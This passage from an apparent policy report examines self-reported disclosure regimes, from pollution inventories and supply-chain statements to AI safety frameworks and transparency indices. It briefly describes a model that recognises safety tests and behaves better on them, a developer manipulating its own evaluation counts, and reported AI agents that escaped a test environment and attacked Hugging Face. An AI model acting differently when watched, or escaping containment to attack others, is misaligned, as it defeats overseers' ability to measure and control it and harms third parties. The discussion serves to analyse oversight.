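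But the companies produced these figures themselves. The law let them estimate their releases instead of measuring them, and they could choose among several estimation methods. When the paper industry adopted new methods for 1994, some mills' reported methanol emissions rose tenfold. A switch in the opposite direction would have looked like a large cut in emissions.

The definitions also allowed plants to relabel their activities. A plant might report an activity as on-site recycling one year and the next year treat it as "in-process recovery", which the register doesn't cover. Graham and Miller cite a study that attributed half the reductions in reported waste between 1991 and 1994 to changes on paper.

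*Are toxics release inventory reductions real?* (1998), a telephone survey of plants, seems to contradict this. It found that changes in operations and production explained over 90% of the reductions in releases, according to Currie and Schmieder's *Fetal Exposures to Toxic Releases and Infant Health* (2008). Both figures could be right, because plants recycle or treat most of their waste and release only about a tenth of it. Relabelling what they recycle would shrink the waste total without affecting releases. The survey is still a weak check, since it relied on plants' own accounts. Also, a plant that cuts production because demand has fallen hasn't become any cleaner.

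*Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compares plants' reported emissions with readings from the EPA's air pollution monitors, which the plants did not control. Large reductions in reported emissions did not always appear in the monitor readings. The paper also checks the first digits of the reported amounts against Benford's law, which says that in many collections of real measurements, about 30% of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9. Plants' reports for lead and nitric acid did not fit this pattern, which suggests that the estimates were inaccurate.

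Neither test proves that a particular plant lied. Cars and small businesses also pollute the air around a monitor, and careless rounding can distort first digits. Self-reported figures can also overstate pollution. ProPublica sent a reporter to investigate an apparent hot spot of cancer-causing air in Portland, and the alarming data turned out to be wrong.

The register does contain real information, though. Currie and Schmieder matched it with birth and death records and found that babies' health was worse when reported releases in their county were higher. The link was much stronger for chemicals thought to harm development than for others, a pattern that would be hard to explain if companies had made up most of the figures.

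How much of the real reduction was due to disclosure is less clear. Congress tightened the rules on toxic air emissions in 1990, soon after the first reports. Three paper mills accounted for 40% of the total fall in releases to surface water. One had closed, one was running below capacity because of weak demand, and one had installed pollution controls under a settlement with the EPA. A law review article, *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, argues that environmental disclosure rules often fail, and that rules with legal consequences show the most promise.

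Companies could also lower their totals by replacing a listed chemical with an unlisted one, however toxic, much as the multitask model would predict. The EPA's checks would probably miss a consistent understatement, such as a medium-sized plant reporting half its true releases every year. According to the EPA's *TRI Data Quality*, its staff mainly call plants that report very large releases, sharp changes from the previous year or odd-looking entries.

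### When a developer marks its own tests

A factory in Gujarat had to hire an outsider to produce its figures, but an AI developer that evaluates its own model can choose the tests, run them, grade the answers and write the system card. Suppose a developer sends a new model 2,000 requests for help with making weapons. The model gives harmful help in response to 60 of them, or 3%, but the developer would like to publish 1%.

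It could report 20 harmful answers instead of 60. It could drop the 200 hardest requests as unrealistic, and if those produced 42 of the harmful answers, the remaining 18 out of 1,800 would be 1%. It could reclassify 40 of the answers as "partial assistance". Or it could count everything honestly on a test that the model recognises, and get 1% from a model that gives harmful help three times as often in real use. Readers of the system card would see the same number in each case.

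No single check would catch all of these. If the developer had to hand over its records, an outside team could re-mark a random 400 of the answers without seeing the developer's verdicts. The team should find about 12 harmful answers, not the 4 implied by a rate of 1%. This check would expose both the false count and the relabelling. To stop the developer from dropping hard requests, a regulator could require it to submit the full list before testing starts and account for every request on it. Neither step would help if the model recognises tests. Catching that requires someone to examine a sample of real conversations, at times the developer doesn't choose and with protection for users' privacy.

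False readings in Gujarat clustered just below a limit, and Chinese cities reported too many days just inside a threshold. Safety frameworks also use thresholds, so a developer gains a great deal if its model scores slightly below the level that would require extra safeguards. Publishing the full set of scores, with a fixed definition of a harmful answer, would make it easier for outsiders to notice results that repeatedly fall just below a threshold.

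Developers usually select their own outside testers, and employers covered by New York City's hiring law choose their own bias auditors. Under a version of the Gujarat reform, developers would pay into a common fund, and a regulator would assign the testers and pay them from it. A second team would repeat some of their work without warning. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year at a time if they need to learn a complicated business, which seems sensible for AI. However, there may be few qualified teams, and some will want to work for the developers later.

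Paying testers for accuracy would be harder to copy. Two engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar readings, but two capable teams can reach very different conclusions about what a model can do, because the results depend heavily on how they prompt it and how long they try. If their pay depended on agreement, both teams might settle for the same superficial test. Back-checks would therefore probably work better for checking how existing answers were scored than for measuring how dangerous a model could be with skilled users.

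Even an accurate figure may not change what the developer does. Gujarat's regulator seldom imposed its harshest penalties on factories slightly over the limit, and those factories hardly changed when their auditors became more honest. A developer that has to publish 3% instead of 1% may still launch the model unless a regulator or major customer is prepared to stop it.

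## Studies of organisations made to disclose their processes

The engineers in Gujarat could check an auditor's reading by measuring the same chimney again. A company's statement that it trains its buyers to spot forced labour is harder to check, and even if it is true, the training may have changed nothing. Many disclosure laws require descriptions of processes like this instead of results, and so do the laws on AI safety frameworks.

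### Why organisations keep structure and practice apart

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, tried to explain why organisations have so many departments, policies and procedures that seem to have little effect on the work. They argued that organisations adopt formal structures partly because outsiders expect a proper organisation to have them. The usual explanation had been that these structures help people coordinate complicated tasks. A company with a safety department finds it easier to raise money and defend itself against a charge of negligence, whether or not the department prevents accidents.

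These structures can hinder the work, because general rules fit particular cases badly and different outsiders want incompatible things. Strictly enforcing every rule and measuring the results would create a public record of an organisation's failures. Organisations therefore keep the structure, let staff work out informally how to do the job, and avoid collecting data that would reveal the difference. Meyer and Rowan call this decoupling, and give the example of hospitals that try to ignore information on cure rates. People inside and outside the organisation then take it on trust that the structure works.

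This can happen without anyone lying. A compliance manager can accurately describe a procedure and sincerely believe it works because nobody has collected the figures that would show it doesn't.

The theory also predicts that decoupling will be worst where outputs are hard to inspect. Buyers can inspect a car, so a carmaker can't survive for long on good procedures alone. Nobody can inspect a school leaver in the same way, so people judge schools by things like the teachers' qualifications. Customers soon find out whether an AI model writes working code, but they can't easily tell whether it would help someone make a weapon, so we should expect more decoupling in safety than in coding. Meyer and Rowan supported the theory with arguments and examples, not measurements.

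### When courts accept the paperwork

The sociologist Lauren Edelman extended the theory to law. She argued that organisations' symbols of compliance can change what courts think the law requires. Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose*, describe the process for American laws against discrimination at work:

1. Congress bans discrimination but leaves it unclear what an employer has to do to comply.
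2. Employers create visible signs of good faith, such as equal opportunity offices and grievance procedures. Lawyers and personnel managers recommend them, and they spread.
3. Many employers change little else. For example, they give the equal opportunity office no power to overrule a manager.
4. When an employee sues, the employer's lawyers present these structures as evidence of fairness.
5. Judges, who have come to regard such structures as normal good management, accept them without asking whether they work.
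6. Employers learn from the rulings that having the structure protects them, so they have less reason to make it effective.

Edelman, Krieger and colleagues tested the later steps in *When organizations rule* (2011). Law students read 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and recorded how judges treated 45 kinds of structure. They counted a judge as deferring if the judge treated a structure as evidence of fairness without examining it, or despite strong evidence that it was inadequate. Deference increased as the structures became more common, and by 1999 it appeared in over 35% of opinions from the lower federal courts.

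Estimates by Krieger and colleagues also suggest that employers benefited nearly as much when a judge deferred to one of their structures without examining it as when the judge examined it and found it adequate. For an employee who would otherwise have an even chance of winning at least part of her case, the estimates imply that the chance falls to about 25% if the judge simply defers and about 23% if the judge finds the structure adequate after examining it.

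In a 2000 case, an employee said that her supervisor had harassed her. Under the company's policy, she had to complain first to her immediate supervisor, the man she was accusing, and had no guarantee against retaliation. The court acknowledged these flaws but still ruled for the company, writing that "any reasonable policy will do". In an earlier case, an appeals court accepted that a company had dismissed a Black employee as part of a general reduction in staff, although he was the only person to lose his job.

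The study can't prove that deference changed the outcome, because a judge who has already decided for the employer may mention the policy only to justify the decision. Krieger and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the association was at least as strong among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. Some of the policies that judges didn't examine may also have been good. But even if deference changed no verdicts, employers who read these opinions would still learn that a weak policy could protect them.

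The nurse in the hiring example would face this problem at a tribunal. The hospital could show the tribunal its fairness reviewer's job description, and the tribunal might not ask how many files the reviewer had opened.

Krieger and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, which found that agreements with a federal agency increased the number of women and minority managers when the agreements included hiring goals and timetables. An outside agency could then check whether a company had met its goals on time. Diversity training and networking programmes did little.

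### Statements about supply chains

The UK's Modern Slavery Act 2015 requires companies with a turnover of at least £36 million to publish a yearly statement on what they have done to keep forced labour out of their business and supply chains. But a company can comply by stating that it has done nothing, and the only sanction for not publishing is a court order to publish. An independent review for the government by Frank Field, Maria Miller and Elizabeth Butler-Sloss (2019) estimated that about 40% of the companies covered were not complying at all. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a campaign group, reported in 2021 that no company had yet faced a court order.

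A similar Californian law, in effect since 2012, requires large retailers and manufacturers to state how far, if at all, they do five things, including auditing their suppliers and training their staff. Birkey, Guidry and colleagues (2018), in *Mandated Social Disclosure*, examined 105 retailers. Most had published something, but the statements were more symbolic than substantive. This research looked at documents, so it can't show whether either law reduced forced labour.

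There is more evidence about conflict minerals. The Dodd-Frank Act, which put mine safety records into financial reports, also required companies to investigate the tin, tungsten, tantalum and gold in their products. If the minerals might have come from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or its neighbours, where armed groups profit from mining, the companies had to trace the source. They filed their first reports in 2014. According to Global Witness and Amnesty International's *Digging for Transparency*, almost 80% of the companies it analysed did less than the legal minimum, and around 85% had not contacted the smelters or refiners that processed their minerals. In *Challenges for Global Supply Chain Sustainability*, Kim and Davis (2016) found that only about 1% of the more than 1,300 companies whose reports they studied could declare their products conflict-free with certainty.

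Companies seemed to get better at tracing their minerals at first. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, estimated that 39% of companies that had investigated in depth could determine their minerals' origin in 2016, up from 23% in 2015. GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024) examined a random sample of 100 of the 1,017 reports filed in 2023 and estimated that 62% of companies that had investigated in depth could not determine the source, up from 53% the year before. With samples this small, the increase may be due to chance, but there is no sign that companies were still improving.

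In many of these reports, companies honestly admit that they don't know where their minerals came from. A phone maker may be many transactions away from the mine, and smugglers mix gold from different places. Some companies probably did everything the law required, so their compliance wasn't just symbolic, and still couldn't find out. But a reader who wants to avoid financing a militia learns little from such a report, whether or not the company made a real effort.

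The audit rule also gave companies a reason to be vague. A company that calls its products conflict-free must obtain an independent audit, but one that reaches no conclusion usually does not need one. Audit Analytics' *Conflict Minerals Update* counted only 19 companies that supplied an audit, about 1.8% of those reporting in 2016. Seven of those 19 still could not reach a conclusion. Apple neither stated whether its products were conflict-free nor obtained an audit.

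Enforcement also weakened in 2017, when staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, announced that they would not recommend action against companies that skipped the in-depth investigation. That position still applied to the reports due in June 2026, according to Mondaq's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026*.

GAO found no evidence that the rule had reduced violence in eastern Congo. Violence had spread, particularly around small gold mines, perhaps partly because gold is easier to move and harder to trace than the other minerals. The SEC disputed some of these findings, and the conflict has many causes that no disclosure rule could remove. However, people GAO interviewed said the rule had encouraged companies to track their minerals. The House Financial Services Committee (2026) has nevertheless asked the president to end, revise or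 waive the requirement, calling it ineffective.

### The chemical industry's promises

Researchers in the supply-chain studies mostly had only companies' own statements, but in the American chemical industry they could compare what companies promised with how much they polluted. Public opinion of the industry worsened during the 1980s, especially after the Bhopal disaster. In 1989 its main trade association responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which required members to adopt six codes containing over 100 management practices.

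The codes required companies to have procedures but set no limits on pollution. For example, members had to keep reducing waste, but a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. Nobody outside the company had to check the assessment, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

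King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared members with other chemical companies, using data on 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then estimated how much pollution a plant of a given size and type would normally produce. This let them judge whether a company polluted heavily for its line of business or was merely large.

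Members polluted more than comparable companies, which is unsurprising because they had the most to gain from a better reputation. They also improved more slowly after 1990, when the rest of the industry began to clean up faster and members continued at about their previous pace. King and Lenox suggest that a shared code can make it harder for outsiders to identify the worst polluters, because every member has the same procedures and logo.

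The evidence that members did worse is less certain than the evidence that they did no better. When King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, although that test depended on the few companies that joined or left. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier. The emissions figures come from the Toxics Release Inventory, so they have the weaknesses described earlier.

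King and Lenox contrast the programme with one run by the American nuclear industry, which Joseph Rees judged highly successful in a study. The nuclear industry's body inspected power stations and was backed by a government regulator. It twice passed its assessments to the regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. King later wrote, in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, that effective programmes rely on impartial evaluation and either pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation.

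### Who publishes only the harmless facts

A company can also describe itself accurately but leave out what matters most. Marquis, Toffel and Zhou studied this in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* (2016), using data from 2004 to 2007 on 4,750 public companies based in 45 countries. For each company, they compared the share of environmental impacts it disclosed with the share of its total environmental damage that those impacts accounted for.

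Suppose a company has ten kinds of impact. It publishes figures for nine, which together cause 20% of the damage, and omits the one that causes the other 80%. It has disclosed 90% of its impacts but only 20% of its damage, and the difference of 70 percentage points measures how selective its disclosure was.

Marquis and colleagues found that more damaging companies were less selective in what they disclosed, particularly in countries where companies faced more scrutiny and were more exposed to international norms. A notorious polluter already has campaigners and journalists looking for omissions, so it risks more by leaving out its main source of damage.

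The researchers did not assign scrutiny at random, so the companies under scrutiny may differ from the others in other ways. If the pattern does hold for AI, the best-known developers will be less selective about what they disclose than a small vendor that supplies a hospital's hiring software, because hardly anyone reads the vendor's documents.

### Plans and management systems that helped

Requiring companies to write down their procedures has sometimes improved results. In the 1990s fourteen American states had laws that made factories study how they used toxic chemicals and write a plan to reduce them. The factories generally chose their own goals and did not have to carry out the plan. The theory of symbolic compliance predicts that factories under such laws would write plans but change little else.

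Bennear (2007) tested this in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* with data on just over 31,000 plants. Plants that had to plan cut their reported toxic releases by roughly 30% more than plants elsewhere, and were more likely to change their production to create less pollution. The effect seems to have lasted about six years.

Planning most likely made managers look for savings they had missed. A factory that finds a leaking valve saves money on chemicals by fixing it, so it has a reason to do so without being forced. Once it has made the cheap improvements, another plan achieves less, which would explain why the effect faded. However, the plants reported these releases themselves.

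A developer that has to plan its safety tests might likewise find faults that it is glad to fix. But delaying a profitable model for six months costs a company more than it saves, and a duty to plan is unlikely to make a company accept that loss.

Evidence on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, is also favourable. Like Responsible Care, it specifies procedures rather than levels of pollution, but it also requires an outside auditor to certify a facility and return for further checks, which Responsible Care did not do in its first decade. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) studied over 3,000 American facilities and found that certified ones reduced their emissions more than others did.

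Well-run facilities may be more likely to seek certification. Potoski and Prakash tried to correct for this using each facility's previous pollution and legal record, but no such correction is perfect. The standard also doesn't require facilities to publish their audit reports, so the study is better evidence on the value of an outside check than on the value of publicity.

### Opening the Federal Reserve's meetings

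Written policies are only part of an organisation's process. The public might learn more from the discussions in which people make decisions than from these policies, if publishing the discussions did not change what people said. The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, provides the best natural experiment on whether publication has this effect.

The Federal Reserve's Federal Open Market Committee meets about eight times a year to set interest rates. Staff taped the meetings to help them write the minutes, and most members believed the tapes were then erased. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, acknowledged that transcripts existed. The committee soon agreed to publish them after five years. Researchers can therefore compare discussions members thought were private with later ones they knew the public would read.

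*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) found that members became less likely to voice disagreement with Greenspan's proposals on interest rates. This fits Prat's model, in which an expert who wants to look competent does what is expected. But at about the same time, the economy entered a long expansion and Greenspan's reputation grew, so members may simply have agreed with him more often.

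Hansen, McMahon and Prat dealt with this problem in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018). They reasoned that newer members had more to gain or lose from their reputations than established ones, so publicity should affect newcomers more, whereas a change in the economy should affect both groups. They used software that sorts words into topics to measure what each member talked about, then compared how the two groups changed after 1993.

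"Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC" found that publishing transcripts of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate meetings had good and bad effects. Members first discuss the state of the economy, which they can prepare for. In this part, newcomers began to cover more topics and cite more figures, which suggests that they were working harder. In the debate on interest rates that follows, they engaged less with their colleagues and kept more closely to the topics of the chairman, Alan Greenspan.

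To compare the two effects, the researchers measured how often other people later spoke about the topics a member had raised. By this measure newcomers became more influential, so the benefit of better preparation seems to have outweighed the harm from conformity. But the study doesn't establish whether the committee set better interest rates.

Conformity appeared even though nobody would read the transcripts for five years, by which time the results of most decisions would be known. Delaying publication therefore does not fully solve the problem. If an AI developer had to publish the minutes of its release meetings, its staff would probably bring better evidence, but some would probably voice their doubts only outside the meetings. An anonymous record of objections might preserve more of the disagreement, but no one has tested that in this setting.

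### When a published process binds

The schemes differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of each feature. But most of the more successful ones included something an outsider could check, or involved changes that also saved money.

| Scheme | What organisations had to commit to | Outside check | Sanction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK slavery statements | A yearly statement, with no required action | None required | Court order to publish | About 40% did not comply |
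| Conflict minerals reports | A yearly inquiry into origin | Mainly for "conflict-free" claims | Weak since 2017 | Many companies could not trace the source |
| Responsible Care, 1990s | Procedures, with no level of pollution | None required | Expulsion, never used | Members improved no faster |
| Pollution planning laws | A plan with the plant's own goals | Varied by state | For failing to plan | Lower reported releases for about six years |
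| ISO 14001 | A management system with the facility's own targets | Certified auditor | Loss of certificate | Larger cuts in emissions |
| Federal hiring agreements | Numerical goals with dates | Government agency | Possible loss of contracts | More women and minority managers |

A process disclosure is most likely to bind an organisation if it contains a specific commitment and a date, and if an outsider can check it and penalise a false statement. "We are committed to fair recruitment" meets none of these conditions. The hospital could instead state that, from 1 March, a recruiter will read every application that scores between 40 and 60 before anyone rejects it. An inspector could then check 50 rejected applications from that range for evidence that somebody had read them. A written policy and a completed training course would not be enough, as the employment cases show.

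A penalty for false statements can make disclosures vaguer if the organisation chooses its own wording. If a hospital can be fined for a false promise about human review but not for leaving the promise out, it will probably return to "we are committed to fair recruitment". The conflict minerals rule had a similar effect when it required an audit for the strongest claim. A legislature can avoid this by setting questions that every organisation must answer, including how many rejected applications a person read last year.

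## Compliance studies of what AI developers and agencies say about their processes

Under California's SB 53, AI developers write their own safety promises, and the state can fine them for breaking one. Developers therefore have much the same reason to be vague as companies had under the conflict minerals rule. New York and the EU have adopted rules with a similar core. Most research on these disclosures examines the documents companies publish, so we know much more about what developers say than about what they do.

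### What the rules require

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of frontier models, defined as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, these developers must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and the law also provides for incident reporting and stronger whistleblower protection.

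Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have the heaviest duties. Their frameworks must explain how they assess catastrophic risks, what thresholds they use and what they will do when a model reaches one. With each new model, they must summarise their risk assessments and describe how much outside evaluators were involved.

A large developer must follow its own framework and must not make materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. But it can change the framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, that is 0.2% of revenue.

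California's AB 2013 required the first disclosures by the same date. Developers who offer generative AI to Californians must post documentation about the training data for any system released since the start of 2022, according to Plural Policy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). AB 2013 contains no penalty of its own, so the state would probably have to enforce it through general consumer law.

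In the EU, duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. Developers must document their models for regulators and for companies that build on them, and publish a summary of their training data. Those with the riskiest models must also assess and reduce the risks. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reported that seven of thirteen major developers had signed the whole code, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. xAI had signed part of it, and five developers, including Meta and DeepSeek, had not signed. Penalties were due to start on 2 August 2026.

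New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) reports that the act has the same computing and revenue thresholds as SB 53, and that large developers must also register with the state. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

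New York is still building the staff to enforce the RAISE Act. Its AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The state attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit on 17 November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

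| Rule | What the public gets | What only officials get | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Safety frameworks and transparency reports | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | In force |
| AB 2013 | A summary of training data | Nothing extra | In force |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | A summary of training data | Technical documents and, for the riskiest models, risk assessments | In force, with penalties due from August 2026 |
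| RAISE Act | Safety frameworks and transparency reports | Incident reports | Starts on 1 January 2027 |

Congress could still override the state laws. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) described a House draft in June that would do so for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft in September that would also displace state AI laws.

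### The argument for publishing first and checking later

SB 53 builds on the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which a group of experts prepared for the state's governor and released in June 2025. According to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025), the report's principles included basing policy on empirical research and making AI systems more transparent.

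The report argues for transparency because developers know far more about their models than governments do. It compares them with tobacco companies, whose own research pointed to the harm of smoking long before the public accepted it. If those companies had been forced to publish what they knew, governments could have acted sooner. The same reasoning supports making AI developers publish their risk assessments now, while lawmakers are still unsure what else to require.

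Another argument for mandated transparency is that detailed safety rules go out of date quickly. A law that specified a test in 2024 might be useless by 2026, whereas a duty to publish current tests still works when the tests change. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for this reason.

But the California Report also called for outside verification, which SB 53 largely leaves out. Silberman and Craig (2025) contrast the law with broader proposals from 2024, which included mandatory third-party audits. Under SB 53, a developer has to say how much outside evaluators were involved, but it could apparently comply by saying that they weren't involved at all. British companies can meet their duty to publish a slavery statement in much the same way.

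In Gujarat, compulsory audits did little good until someone started repeating the auditors' readings. SB 53 doesn't require audits, so the state depends on employees to report false statements, or on investigators to find them after something has gone wrong.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI alleges that the company gave the public misleading assurances that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

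No court has ruled on these claims. If the state is right, OpenAI's practice differed from the process it described, and this became known because a victim noticed an attack, not because anyone checked the description.

The case also tests whether officials can get the facts they ask for. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. A court that can order OpenAI to hand over the records and impose penalties would meet Bovens's definition of a forum. OpenAI's published assurances gave the state specific claims to dispute, which is a benefit of process disclosure even without routine checks.

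### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored developers' disclosures since 2023, before any of these rules applied. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index has 100 yes-or-no indicators. In the 2025 edition, 34 cover the resources used to build a model (such as data and computing power), 30 the model itself, and 36 its use. A company gets a point for each piece of information it discloses in enough detail.

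Two researchers score every indicator separately and then settle their disagreements. In 2025 they agreed 89.4% of the time. Each company then sees its draft score and can object or provide more information, which raised the final scores by an average of 9.7 points.

The score measures how much a company discloses, not how safe it is. A developer gets a point for publishing its risk thresholds even if they are far too high. The scorers also judge whether a statement is specific enough, but a specific statement can still be false.

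The index's average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025. Much of the rise in 2024 came from a change of method. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves, but in 2024 they asked companies to write their own reports, which could include unpublished information. Each company disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. The researchers therefore got companies to publish more by asking them specific questions and publishing the results.

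### How much of the fall in 2025 was real

A large part of the drop from 58 to 41 comes from changes in which companies were scored rather than a general retreat from transparency. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were new to the index in 2025 and averaged about 22 points. Without them, the average would have been 49.

Nine companies appeared in both years, and seven of them scored lower in 2025. Wan and colleagues give exact changes for all nine except AI21 Labs, whose score fell slightly.

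| Company | Change from 2024 to 2025 | Who wrote the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | +31 | The company |
| Writer | +16 | The company |
| Amazon | −2 | The company |
| Anthropic | −5 | The researchers |
| Google | −6 | The company |
| OpenAI | −14 | The company |
| Meta | −29 | The company |
| Mistral | −37 | The researchers |

These eight changes average to a fall of about six points, roughly a third of the headline drop. Among the six companies in the table that wrote their own reports in both years, the average fell by less than one point, because IBM and Writer gained almost as much as the other four lost combined. Mistral's fall partly reflects a change in which model the researchers scored, from one with open weights in 2024 to a closed one in 2025.

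Even the smaller figure isn't a like-for-like comparison, because the researchers rewrote most of the index. Of the 100 indicators, nine stayed the same, 36 were revised and 55 were new. Some became stricter. For example, companies used to get a point for loosely describing what their model could do, but now they have to list the abilities they specifically trained it for. A company that published the same information in both years could therefore have lost points.

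Some companies published less. AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data in 2024 but not in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power, and Meta released no technical report for its Llama 4 model. Seven companies wrote their own reports for the 2025 index, down from fourteen the year before. One company that declined said its team was too busy.

So the index is good evidence that particular companies became less open about particular facts, but not that transparency across the whole industry fell by anywhere near 17 points.

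### What companies choose to disclose

The pattern within a single year is more reliable than the trend across years, because every company faced the same questions. Twelve of the thirteen companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four published the results of pre-release risk tests when they released the model. Three published evidence on how well their safeguards worked. None adequately disclosed how many test questions had appeared in the model's training data, an overlap that could make a model look more capable than it is.

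Economic theory would predict much of this, since good test scores attract customers and evidence of risk can lead to lawsuits. It also predicts that expert buyers will get more information than ordinary consumers. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored more than twice as high on average as those that sell to both businesses and consumers. But the first group included only four companies, one of which was IBM, whose 95 points were the highest score in the index's history.

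IBM's result also illustrates Heald's warning that organisations learn to report in the ways assessors want. In 2025 the researchers gave companies a sample answer for each indicator, and almost every IBM answer followed the sample's format. IBM supplied real information, including an estimate that its model had cost $10 million to build. But a company that puts a lot of work into the questionnaire will outscore an equally open company that doesn't.

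The scores don't yet show much about whether the EU's rules work. Companies that had signed the code of practice scored 11 points higher on average than those that hadn't, but Wan and colleagues don't attribute the gap to the code, which came out halfway through their study. (One of the index's leaders also helped to write the code.) They did find that the code had influenced what companies wrote. For example, Google's latest safety framework covers harmful manipulation, a risk named in the code.

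### Longer frameworks and weaker promises

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tries to assess the quality of companies' safety practices. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

| Company | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework |
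|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C− |
| Z.ai | D− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− |
| xAI | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

The institute is a campaigning organisation that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and its choice of indicators reflects that aim. It grades companies partly on whether they endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised, and on whether they answered its survey, so the overall grades partly measure agreement and cooperation with the institute. Its findings about the text of safety frameworks are easier to trust because anyone can compare the old and new versions.

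As deadlines under American and European rules approached, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks. But all except xAI weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models came close to a danger threshold. Some now say that whether they pause depends on what their competitors do.

Several frameworks also leave it unclear who can stop a release. The index reports that OpenAI's leaders can override the company's safety advisory group, and that outsiders can't tell which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a launch over its executives' objections. xAI has thresholds but no procedure linking them to release decisions. These arrangements resemble the powerless equal opportunity offices in Edelman's research.

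The threat of fines may have encouraged companies to weaken their pledges, since a company can't break a promise it has withdrawn. Competition is at least as plausible an explanation, because a developer that pauses alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, with or without SB 53. Researchers would need internal records or interviews to find out which mattered more.

A weaker pledge can also be more honest. Suppose a developer never intended to pause development on its own and now admits it. Its conduct hasn't changed, but outsiders know better what to expect and can ask the government for a binding rule. The public loses protection only if the developer would have kept its original promise. The same revision can therefore reasonably raise a developer's score on a transparency index and lower its score on a safety index.

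### The world's largest companies

Most organisations that use AI don't develop frontier models, so these laws don't apply to them. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined what large companies in general say about AI risks. They collected 539 public documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900, including an annual report from every company. They used a language model to search the documents for any acknowledgement of 24 kinds of AI risk, and people checked the results.

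Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none of the 24 risks. The researchers estimate that the share among the largest 1,000 was 62%, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

Five familiar risks, including discrimination, fraud and loss of privacy, accounted for more than half of all the acknowledgements companies made. Among companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system will pursue goals its makers didn't intend. The sample didn't include OpenAI or Anthropic because neither was a listed company when the researchers drew it.

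Saeri and colleagues also compared these statements with the judgements of 272 experts on AI risk. Companies in more vulnerable industries were more likely to acknowledge a risk, so the statements contain some information. But companies that the experts considered most responsible for dealing with a risk were no more likely than others to mention it.

Saeri and colleagues accept that disclosure is an imperfect proxy for what companies do. A bank might manage a risk well but say nothing, to avoid helping competitors. Another might copy a paragraph about AI bias from its lawyers' template and do nothing about the problem. The study's funder, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, reviewed its design, but Saeri and colleagues say the bank did not influence the analysis.

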